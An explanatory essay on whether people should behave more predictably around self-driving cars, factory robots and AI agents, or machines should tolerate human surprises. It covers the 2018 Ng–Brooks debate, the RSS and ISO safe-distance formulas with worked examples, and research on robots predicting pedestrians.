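# Should people become more predictable to AI, or AI more tolerant of people?

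## What the choice is and where it arises

Driverless taxis, factory robots and office software agents choose some of their own actions around people. To choose well, they need to predict what those people will do next, but people often do something else. A pedestrian may step off the kerb and turn back, or a worker may reach into a robot's path to pick up a dropped screw. Designers can build machines that cope with such surprises, or they can ask people to behave more predictably. The choice largely determines who has to do the work of adapting.

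The choice matters more as automated vehicles and AI agents become more common. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was then operating in 15 US cities (Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Waymo's cars are automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a person supervising, and they are also robotaxis because they carry paying passengers. Offices are starting to use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools on a person's behalf. Agents don't pose the physical danger that cars do, but they also have to guess what a person meant or will want next.

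### The 2018 exchange

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and former Baidu executive, made the plainest case for more predictable people in the summer of 2018, a few months after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Russell Brandom, who was writing for The Verge about how far off self-driving cars still were, asked him whether current systems could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never met one before. Ng replied that many teams could handle a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing on one in the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said developers should not build AI to solve the pogo stick problem, but should work with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate". He added, "Safety isn't just about the quality of the AI technology." Ng had a stake in the answer because his venture fund had invested in Drive.ai, a self-driving start-up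 that his wife co-founded.

Ng had already made a fuller case that May in *Self-driving cars are here*, an open letter announcing a Drive.ai shuttle service in Frisco, Texas. On its own, the remark sounds like an excuse for his product. The letter starts from what AI could not do. No team had a realistic plan for reading a construction worker's hand gestures, so Drive.ai would keep its vans inside a fixed boundary (a geofence) and find another way for the workers to reach its operations staff. The company painted the vans bright orange to make them recognisable and fitted exterior panels to do the job of a driver's eye contact. It also promised education programmes, reasoning that school buses and delivery trucks already behave differently from ordinary cars and that self-driving cars are another class of vehicle with its own behaviour. Ng's request that people be lawful and considerate comes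 after these measures, and he also calls safety the responsibility of every self-driving company.

Later that summer, Ng also argued from history, telling the Los Angeles Times that people had learned not to stand on railway tracks and that drivers had learned to slow down near a school bus because children may dart out.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, rejected this idea in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He sarcastically attributed Ng's remarks to an invented "Professor Confused", but his objections were serious. He argued that the industry had promised to end road deaths on the streets as they are, not to build cars that are safe only once every bystander has been trained. If governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they should ask now and prevent some 35,000 deaths a year on US roads without any robots. But people still drive drunk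 even though it is illegal. Brooks also objected that bystanders, who get nothing from the ride, would be blamed when a car hit them.

Gary Marcus, a psychology professor at New York University who studies human and artificial intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". Marcus said that if self-driving cars can be safe only when completely segregated from pedestrians and human drivers, that technology already exists in the form of trains.

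The drunk-driving point is a good argument against any design whose safety depends on people following instructions. It does not apply to the orange paint, the panels or the geofence, which demand little or nothing of passers-by, and Marcus was answering a proposal for total segregation that Ng had not made. But Ng's railway comparison is weaker than it looks. Brooks had pointed out in an earlier essay that rails physically restrict where a train can go. People therefore only have to learn to keep off the tracks, whereas a car may turn up on any street. People's street habits also did not always change through learning alone, since carmakers lobbied for the jaywalking laws of the 1920s.

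Brad Templeton, who has worked on how robots and pedestrians interact at Google and at the robot company Starship, took a position between them. In *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, a post from before the row, he had laid down a "first law of robocars" for practical reasons: improve the car to match the world, and do not expect the world to change for the car. A car that needs altered streets can drive only where somebody has altered them, its maker has to wait for other people to do the work, and cities change very slowly. After the row, in *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, Templeton still treated it as an absolute requirement that the car put pedestrians at no more risk than human drivers do, but he granted part of Ng's point. Most people who cross mid-block already do so cautiously, and sensible ones do not dart out from behind a parked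 van, so pedestrians accommodate human drivers every day. On this view, the question is how much more pedestrians should accommodate a machine than they already accommodate human drivers, which seems a better question than whether people should adapt at all.

Uber and Waymo both rejected the idea of relying on changed behaviour, telling the Los Angeles Times that they were aiming for cars that handle the world as it is. Waymo's growth since then is some evidence that this is achievable, though its cars still need human help. By mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, accepted that Waymo appeared to have delivered a self-driving taxi service, but he listed the people who support it, including remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a passenger left open.

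The debate is older than computers. The Chicago World's Fair of 1933 had an unofficial motto, which the Encyclopedia of Chicago gives as "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". The Chicago Public Library's version has the softer ending "Man Adapts". University of Illinois Press' *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair* counts the fan dancer Sally Rand among those at the fair who challenged the motto. Ergonomics, the study of designing work and equipment for the people who use them, later adopted the opposite rule, that the job should fit the worker. Norman (1994), in *Things That Make Us Smart*, argued for machines that fit human minds. As Kirkus Reviews noted, he reversed the motto to "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms", which, like the original, has one side do all the conforming.

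### Predictability, legibility and tolerance

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "predictable" as one property, so it helps to distinguish two properties of the person and one of the machine. Predictability is how well the machine can forecast a person's next action from the information it has. Legibility is how easily the machine can determine a person's position, intention or knowledge. Tolerance is the machine's ability to stay safe and useful when people do something it did not forecast. The table gives invented examples from a street crossing, a robot cell (the work area around a factory robot) and an office.

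| | Crossing | Robot cell | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A walker always waits for the green signal | An assembler fits the same bolts in the same order all shift | A manager approves every refund under $50 |
| Legibility | A walker faces the traffic and raises a hand | An assembler stands in full view of the cell's camera | A manager writes down which customers get exceptions, and why |
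| Tolerance | The car stops safely for someone who crosses on red | The arm slows when a hand appears in an odd place, then resumes | The agent drafts the unusual refund and asks before sending it |

The first two terms come from robotics, where they originally described the robot. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) studied how people interpret a robot arm's movement. They define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion as motion that an observer who knows the goal would expect. The inferences run in opposite directions, from action to goal and from goal to action. If a robot hand is reaching for a green object with a red one close by, a straight reach is predictable, but early on it could be heading for either object. Swinging wide of the red object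 makes the goal clear sooner, but the observer would not expect that path. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting, which people make legible for others but leave to habit in a diary.

The mathematics is short. Write G for a possible goal and ξ for the part of the movement seen so far. By Bayes' rule the observer's belief in a goal is

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) × P(G)

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(ξ | G) is how likely the movement would be if that were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, which might simply be its length. Predictable motion is low-cost motion towards the known goal. Legible motion makes the left-hand side high for the true goal early in the movement.

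Now suppose the roles are reversed, and a car is watching a woman walk towards a kerb that has both a crossing and a bus stop. She is equally likely to want either. If she walks straight up to the kerb 80% of the time whichever she wants, her approach is easy to forecast, but seeing it leaves the chance that she will cross at 50%. Suppose instead that she raises a hand to the traffic on 5% of the occasions when she means to cross and 0.5% of those when she is waiting for a bus. A forecast would rarely include that gesture, but detecting it raises the chance that she will cross to about 91%.

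Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility concerns only goals. For people near machines, position matters just as much, and a machine may be able to locate someone without predicting what they will do, or the reverse. A car can locate a cyclist exactly if she carries a radio beacon, but it may not predict that she will swerve round a pothole. A commuter who crosses at the same spot at ten past eight every morning is very predictable, but without a beacon a car may not detect him today because a parked van hides him. Templeton similarly says that a robocar fit for the road will practically always have detected a nearby pedestrian, and that working out what the pedestrian plans to do is harder.

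People can be predictable without obeying the law. In the part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Brooks lived, people crossed the street wherever they liked, following rules that every local driver knew. Someone might step partly into the road, expecting the second approaching car to stop but not the first. A local driver could forecast this quite well, but a newcomer's car could not. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) identifies norms and infrastructure, alongside law, as things that order behaviour on the road. Asking people to be lawful therefore makes them more predictable to a machine whose forecasts assume the traffic code, but it helps less if the machine has learned the habits of the street.

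Tolerance can substitute for the other two up to a point. Templeton observes that when a car cannot tell whether a pedestrian has noticed it, it can stay safe by assuming the pedestrian has not. But the car then has to drive more slowly, and few people want every robocar to drop to 15 mph on a 30 mph street whenever somebody on the pavement might be about to cross. No software can stop a car in time for a person who appears inside its stopping distance.

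### Ways to reduce the mismatch

Engineers, employers and governments have four basic ways to narrow the gap, plus a fifth in which both people and AI adapt. Ng's plan for Frisco used the first four, which is partly why it was a little unfair to judge it by one sentence about pogo sticks.

One option is for the machine to tolerate unpredictable people, which is Templeton's first law and the goal that Uber and Waymo professed. This doesn't necessarily require better prediction. According to Ng, a Drive.ai van that was unsure of a tricky manoeuvre would stop and ask a remote operator for advice, so its tolerance depended on staff time. The usual complaint is that tolerant machines are too timid. Brooks expected driverless cars that could not join in the give and take of a street to be "very wimpy drivers" who slowed everyone down.

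Alternatively, the person can signal. Highways Magazine quoted a proposal to replace construction workers' hand signals with wireless beacons or apps that direct cars. The worker does the same job in the same place but must also announce it in a form that a machine can read. When such signalling becomes a duty, it is a legibility requirement, a term that covers duties to carry a device, write things down or submit to recording. Drive.ai's orange paint and exterior panels instead make the machine legible to people.

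Conforming requires more of people because they have to change how they act. The Los Angeles Times explained that software can identify pedestrians more easily when they keep to crosswalks, because road markings and stoplights provide context. In an office, a manager conforms by filling in an AI agent's form instead of sending it a quick, vague message.

Keeping people and machines in separate spaces removes most of the need to predict what people will do. Brooks pointed to airport trains, where glass walls and doors always separate passengers from the track, and thought geofenced cars were more likely than public acceptance of unsafe ones. A fence around a factory robot works the same way, as does limiting an office agent's account to one folder. Separation is politically difficult on streets. Brooks had once predicted that some major city would ban human-driven cars from a large area so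 that driverless cars could operate freely there, but in 2026 he conceded that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had considered it.

The fifth way is mutual adaptation, in which people and machines each adjust their behaviour to the other. Human drivers and pedestrians do this constantly. In Central Square, a shopping district in Cambridge, Brooks saw pedestrians notice a driver waiting patiently to turn, stop short of the crosswalk and wave the car through. A driverless car would have to recognise the wave and give some sign in return, or people would soon stop waving cars through. Nine years later, Brooks still complained that bystanders had no way to communicate with a Waymo. He contrasted the car with the warehouse robots his own company makes, which any worker can grab by the handlebar and redirect.

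Mutual adaptation can also have bad results that nobody planned. Templeton expects people to step out in front of robocars once they feel sure the cars will brake, and passengers whose coffee spills when the cars brake to start emailing video of the incident to the police.

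## How assumptions about people set safe distances

The simplest way to make a machine tolerant is to do almost no prediction. The designer decides the worst thing a nearby person might reasonably do, and the machine keeps enough room to cope with it. This room is a safety margin, which is the extra distance, time or checking that allows for uncertainty about what a person will do. A car that stays 40 metres behind the next one doesn't have to predict whether the driver ahead is about to brake. The designer only has to assume a limit on how hard that driver will brake, and the distance the car needs depends heavily on that limit.

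A machine that works around people has to assume some limit on what they will do, because one that allowed for everything they could physically do would never move. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a highway surrounded by other cars. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such positions altogether only by staying in the parking lot. Human drivers manage because the law requires them to take only reasonable care, which means guarding against other people's plausible mistakes but not extreme ones. The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, set out to express this duty of care mathematically and called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

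### The gap behind another car

RSS formalises five common-sense rules. A car should not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It should treat right of way as something others give, take care where it cannot see far, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. The rule about hitting from behind has the simplest mathematics.

Suppose one car is following another in a single lane, and the driver in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. For a moment the rear car does not respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, though less sharply than the car in front. The gap was long enough if the rear car still stops short of the front one. The smallest such gap is

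d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_min. The hardest braking expected of the front car is b_max. If the sum is negative, d is zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, v_r + ρa. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward before it stops. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

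Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove by induction that a car that responds this way whenever the gap falls below d will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove that the lengthwise part of RSS is safe and optimal. Little in the mathematics is still open to dispute, but people disagree about the numbers that go into it.

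In this example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s² and b_min at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. If the driver ahead may brake at 8 m/s², the front car travels 25 m before stopping, so the gap d has to be 40.4 m. If that driver will brake at 6 m/s² at most, the front car travels 33.3 m and a gap of 32.0 m is enough. A car 5 m long then occupies d + 5 metres of lane, so the lane carries 3,600 × 20 / (d + 5) vehicles an hour.

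| Hardest braking expected ahead | Gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| No limit (the car ahead stops dead) | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

If drivers never braked harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap could therefore be about 8 m shorter per car than if they might brake at 8 m/s², and the same lane could carry 22% more traffic. This estimate is generous because it assumes every car holds exactly the minimum gap at a steady speed. It is also hard to see how drivers could keep to the limit. People brake at 8 m/s² in emergencies, such as when a child runs into the road, and a driver who stuck to 6 m/s² would put the child at greater risk to protect the car behind.

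Engineers can also shorten the gap by changing the automated car. If the rear car responds in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5, the gap falls to 31.1 m, even though the driver ahead may still brake at 8 m/s². If it keeps the slower response but brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 4, the gap is 29.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect robotic cars to respond faster and brake harder than typical human drivers. Passengers dislike harder braking, however, and the next driver back has to react to it. Still, either change shortens the gap more than a promise of gentler braking from the driver in front would, and neither requires that driver's cooperation.

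### The gap around a robot arm

Factories apply similar reasoning in speed and separation monitoring, where the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common three-zone arrangement in which the robot works at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red zone. The protective separation distance determines the size of the zones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot system.

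The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops, v_h × (T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time. S_r is how far the robot moves while reacting and S_s how far it moves while stopping. C is how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing monitors the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The person in this formula walks straight at the robot without slowing down, as if they had not noticed it.

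Anyone who claims to meet ISO 10218-2, ISO's main standard for robot installations, now has to follow the separation distance calculation. The standard's second edition (ISO, 2025) took in most of the 2016 technical specification and put the calculation in Annex L, which is normative. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition listed speed and separation monitoring among four methods of collaboration without explaining how to carry it out.

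The walking speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which the 2025 edition cites as a normative reference. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that ISO 13855 sets the speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. ISO 10218-2 also covers only workplaces that admit working adults and keep the public out. A robot cell can use a single figure for everyone partly because this scope excludes children.

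For a worked example, take the settings that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used for a conventional controller: a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a fixed allowance of 0.25 m, which can stand in for C and the two Z terms. Suppose the arm is moving towards a worker at 1 m/s. It needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to brake, which gives her 0.55 seconds in which to approach:

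S_p = (1.6 × 0.55) + (1.0 × 0.15) + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 m

Her walking accounts for 0.88 m of the 1.48 m safe distance. If a tracking system measures her approaching at 0.8 m/s, that part halves and the safe distance falls to 1.04 m. Alternatively, the arm can run at nearly 1.5 m/s with the distance kept at 1.48 m.

Robot cells have usually had no measurement of how fast people are moving. Parma and colleagues report that suppliers have begun to offer certified real-time tracking of people since a technical specification for it was published in 2022. Continuous measurement can greatly reduce the safe distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach in the time available, which let a robot keep working with somebody about 0.2 m away.

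However, a worker can exceed her measured speed. If she speeds up to 1.6 m/s just as the arm starts to react, she covers 0.88 m before it stops instead of 0.44 m, and the extra 0.44 m is more than the 0.25 m allowance. Replacing the default with a measurement therefore brings back a small forecast that she will keep moving the same way for the next half-second. Parma and colleagues include her measured acceleration, which accounts for a worker who is already speeding up, but they rely on the fixed allowance for any sudden change.

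As with cars, a better robot needs less distance without any new assumption about people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within a tenth of a second. Even if the robot moves at 5 m/s and the person is still assumed to approach at 1.6 m/s, it needs only 0.236 m, plus the allowances its sensors require for intrusion and for uncertainty about the person's position.

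The cautious default can make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues ran a simulated arm through a repeating pick-and-place task for just over four hours, against recordings of a person's movements. Under the conventional rule with its constant 1.6 m/s, the arm finished 41 laps and averaged 15% of its planned speed, which is too slow to be much use to a factory. One of their predictive controllers finished 994 laps. That comparison exaggerates the value of prediction, because the conventional controller had to stay on its path while the predictive one could swerve around the person, and did so excessively.

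Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, report a smaller gain from real production. They kept the 1.6 m/s assumption and studied where people went. They recorded two working cells with a depth camera over several shifts, and in both the operators spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture. Where people go matters because a large protective field lets the arm move fast, but passers-by keep triggering stops. A small field is interrupted less often but forces the arm to move more slowly, unless it can brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues replayed the recorded movements against each field that the layout allowed and chose the one that would lose the least time.

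In one cell, this cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The camera data only informed a proposal, which a safety engineer then reviewed, so a tracking error could make the proposal worse but could not make the cell unsafe. The workers did not have to move differently, but they had to work in front of a camera.

Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company to take part. Firms were unsure about data protection, and those that did join were reluctant to reopen a safety case that had already passed. The pattern was similar in a survey of German robot integrators that they cite, where 75% said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32% thought it worth using data to reassess a cell already in operation. Even when a firm could safely relax its assumptions about people, it may decide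 that the time saved would not justify the paperwork.

### Who picks the numbers

Robot builders have a default speed to assume for an approaching person, but carmakers have no equivalent for most of what people do on roads. The nearest thing is IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering body IEEE. It concerns reasonably foreseeable behaviour, the human conduct that a standard or law requires designers to plan for. IEEE's overview of the standard (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

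IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a vehicle's safety model must contain in common driving situations. When one car follows another, the only required assumption is that the car in front will brake no harder than some maximum. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions include a maximum speed, rate of turning and response time. The crossing scenario covers people who walk against the signal, and the junction scenario covers drivers who ignore the right of way. So a designer who follows the standard cannot simply assume that people will obey the law, as Ng hoped governments would ask them to.

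The standard doesn't set the values. It requires a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but the developer has to decide whether that is 6 m/s² or 10. There are good reasons to leave this open, since cars brake differently on ice and people cross the road differently in different cities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness. IEEE's working group has since published IEEE 3321-2024, a separate guide to ways of identifying and validating values, but complying with it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

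In early 2022 IEEE could find only two such assumptions in regulation. Germany's rules for automated vehicles permit the assumption that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 45.4 m in the earlier example. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre, which IEEE read as an implicit line between ordinary and exceptional events.

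Measuring what people do doesn't settle which assumptions developers should use. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, analyzed almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen and took the most extreme value they found for each of the standard's assumptions. Among 328 cases of a vehicle driving ahead of another, the hardest braking was 2.01 m/s², which is gentler than the 4 m/s² of the rear car in the example above. With that value, the RSS formula would return a gap of zero at 45 mph, and its proof would no longer apply, because it requires the front car to brake harder than the rear car. The assumption would be unsafe because it describes a few quiet hours on a road with a 50 km/h limit, where presumably nobody had to make an emergency stop.

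The same footage produced the opposite problem with pedestrians. The fastest person crossing reached 8.24 m/s, a flat-out sprint, and under this method one such runner sets the bound for everybody. An observed maximum can rise but never fall as the recording gets longer, so the bound depends on how long the researcher films. Somebody still has to decide how rare an event must be before the machine may ignore it.

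The speed assumed for pedestrians determines who adapts. IEEE's overview includes a range of published speeds: an average of 1.5 m/s at one type of crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one source, and 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers in others, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. Suppose a woman is standing 3 m from the path of a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². However close the car is to her, it must be able to stop by the time she could reach its path. If she can move at 1.5 m/s, the car can drive at 27 mph. If she can move at 4.6 m/s, it must stay under 3 mph. If she can move at 12.4 m/s, she could reach its path before it begins to brake.

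Drivers on ordinary streets pass people at 30 mph, so they already assume that hardly anyone will leap off the kerb. If a self-driving car assumes that pedestrians won't move suddenly, its passengers get a quicker ride, but pedestrians have to behave as assumed. Allowing for more sudden movements gives pedestrians more freedom and slows the passengers and the traffic behind them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the RSS parameters, since these amount to a list of what drivers, robotic or human, may assume about one another. The case for this is stronger than they make it, because a company that sets its own parameters gains from optimistic ones, and some of the people who would be hurt when those prove wrong are not its customers.

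### Behaviour outside the bound

A safe distance protects only against behaviour within the bound it assumes. Suppose the rear car in the example keeps the 32.0 m gap, which assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², but that car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car speeds up during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², as the rule permits, it hits the car in front at about 8 m/s (18 mph). Even a bound of 10 m/s² would not cover a car ahead that runs into a stationary lorry, because the collision stops it far more abruptly than brakes could. Likewise, a worker who trips and falls towards a robot arm may be moving faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

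Designers therefore add backup protections. The last of the five RSS rules requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, no matter who broke the assumptions. Robot standards provide for power and force limiting, which caps how hard a robot can press or strike a person. Neither helps much if the machine fails to detect the person, and IEEE excludes errors of perception and prediction from its standard.

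Widening the bound is the obvious remedy, but it soon requires much larger gaps. With no limit on the braking of the car ahead, the gap in the example grows to 65.4 m, and the lane carries over a third less traffic than it did with the limit of 8 m/s². A fixed bound also makes machines keep far enough from every driver and worker to allow for the most extreme behaviour the designer considered, though the great majority will never do anything close to it. To work closer to people at the same level of risk, a machine needs some evidence of what the particular person in front of it is about to do.

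## How machines predict people and what they do when the prediction fails

A machine measures how a particular person is moving and forecasts where she might go next. It plans around those forecasts and revises them as new measurements arrive. A wrong forecast does no harm if the machine can correct it in time, so how it responds to an error matters as much as how often it is right.

### From sensing to a plan

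The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how an early self-driving car predicted the movements of other road users. The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then generated several possible paths from the object's past positions and the goal typical of its class. For example, the software usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan, preferably by gently adjusting its speed or direction.

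Planning is harder when the forecasts differ. Suppose a car is approaching a man at the kerb at 30 mph, with a 90% chance that he will wait and a 10% chance that he will step out. The planner can look for a next move that is acceptable either way. If the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. It can hold its speed until it is 25 m away, and by then the man may have turned to walk along the pavement. If he is still at the kerb, the car slows down. At 15 mph it needs only 8 m to stop, so it can keep moving for longer and still be able to stop.

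If no path is safe enough, the car brakes. It also needs a fallback for when its driving system fails. Regulators call this fallback a minimal risk condition, and Arizona's rules define it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that stops too readily is not much use. Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*: once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

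Robots have trouble in crowds partly because their forecasts of where people will be become less precise with time. Suppose a robot knows where a woman is now, but its estimate of her velocity could be wrong by 0.5 m/s in any direction. Two seconds from now she could be anywhere in a circle 2 m across, or about 3 m² of floor. In a crowd with one person per square metre, these circles add up to three times the area of the floor, and hardly any clear space remains. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this the "uncertainty explosion".

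Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so better forecasts of each person would not be enough to solve it. Even if a robot knew everyone's path exactly, the gaps in a dense crowd might all be too narrow for it. People get through such crowds because others turn a shoulder or shorten a step to let them pass. A robot that treats everyone's path as fixed doesn't account for this, so it fails to find a route that a person would find.

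Their remedy was to forecast the robot and the crowd together. If f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the paths of the people around it, and z is everything it has measured so far, the joint forecast is

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ × p(f_R | z) × p(f_1 | z) × … × p(f_n | z)

Each p on the right is a forecast for one walker alone. The factor ψ is close to 1 when all the paths stay well apart and falls towards zero when any two come close at the same moment. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step along its own path, and calculates again.

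For example, suppose a robot meets a woman head-on in an aisle. A forecast that ignores the robot gives her an 80% chance of walking straight on and a 20% chance of moving over. Suppose also that, if the robot goes straight, ψ is 0.01 when she walks straight on and 0.6 when she moves over. Multiplying each chance by its ψ gives 0.008 and 0.12. Once these are rescaled to add up to 100%, the chance that she will move over rises from 20% to 94%. A planner that used only the first forecast would have stopped.

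Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this approach in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). Over about three months, their robot completed 488 runs across 6 m of floor. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. At close to one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

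The cafeteria's customers had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. They mostly overlooked the first version in a crowd, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. An operator stayed within a few metres for safety, which probably affected how people moved.

Because this remedy relies on mutual adaptation, the 94% in the example depends on the assumption that the woman has noticed the robot and can move over. Someone reading a phone might not notice it, and someone using a wheelchair in a narrow aisle might have no room to move. A wrong assumption is less dangerous with a small, slow robot than with a car.

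*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) has the robot do more of the adapting. The method predicts the area where the robot would freeze or get in people's way, then steers the robot around it. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult indoor scenarios compared with earlier methods. Pedestrians do not have to change their behavior, but the robot needs enough free space for a detour.

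### Lowering confidence after a surprise

A forecast can also fail because a person has a perfectly good reason for her behaviour that the robot knows nothing about. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a robot a way to detect this and become more cautious. They started from a common model in which people tend to choose the actions that serve their goals best:

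P(action) = exp(β × value of the action to the person) / the sum of the same expression over all possible actions

The number β sets how strongly the forecast favours the action that the robot's model rates best. When β is zero, the forecast treats every action as equally likely, and when β is very large, it predicts that the person will almost always take the best-rated action. Researchers had traditionally called β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as the robot's confidence in its own model. This is fairer to the person, because someone who walks around a coffee spill looks irrational only if the robot hasn't detected the spill.

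Suppose a woman can reach a door by walking 5 m straight to it or 6 m along a curve. If the value of each route is minus its length, the values are −5 and −6. With β at 10, she is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to take the straight route as the detour, so a robot could plan to fly through the space that the detour would use. With β at 0.05, the straight route has a 51% chance and the detour 49%, so the robot has to keep both clear.

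The robot can assign a probability to each possible value of β and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person moves. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that β is 10 and a 10% probability that it is 0.05. Its overall forecast gives the detour about a 5% chance. If the woman takes the detour, the probability that β is 0.05 rises to 99.9%, because the detour would be almost impossible if β were 10. The robot's forecast for her next choice of the same kind is then close to 50–50.

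Confidence returns more slowly. Each expected choice roughly doubles the odds in favour of the high value, so the two values become equally likely again after about eleven such choices. Fisac and colleagues sped up this recovery by giving older observations less weight.

The tests used 48 recorded walks by 16 people. A simulated quadcopter had to fly across the room while keeping the estimated chance of a collision below 1%. When people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter knew about, it did equally well with β fixed at 10, fixed at 0.05 or adjusted during flight. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from its model, the adaptive version kept further away from them than either fixed version and also arrived sooner. In a third test, people walked back to a place that was not on its list of goals. All three versions kept similar distances from people, but the adaptive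 one was several seconds faster.

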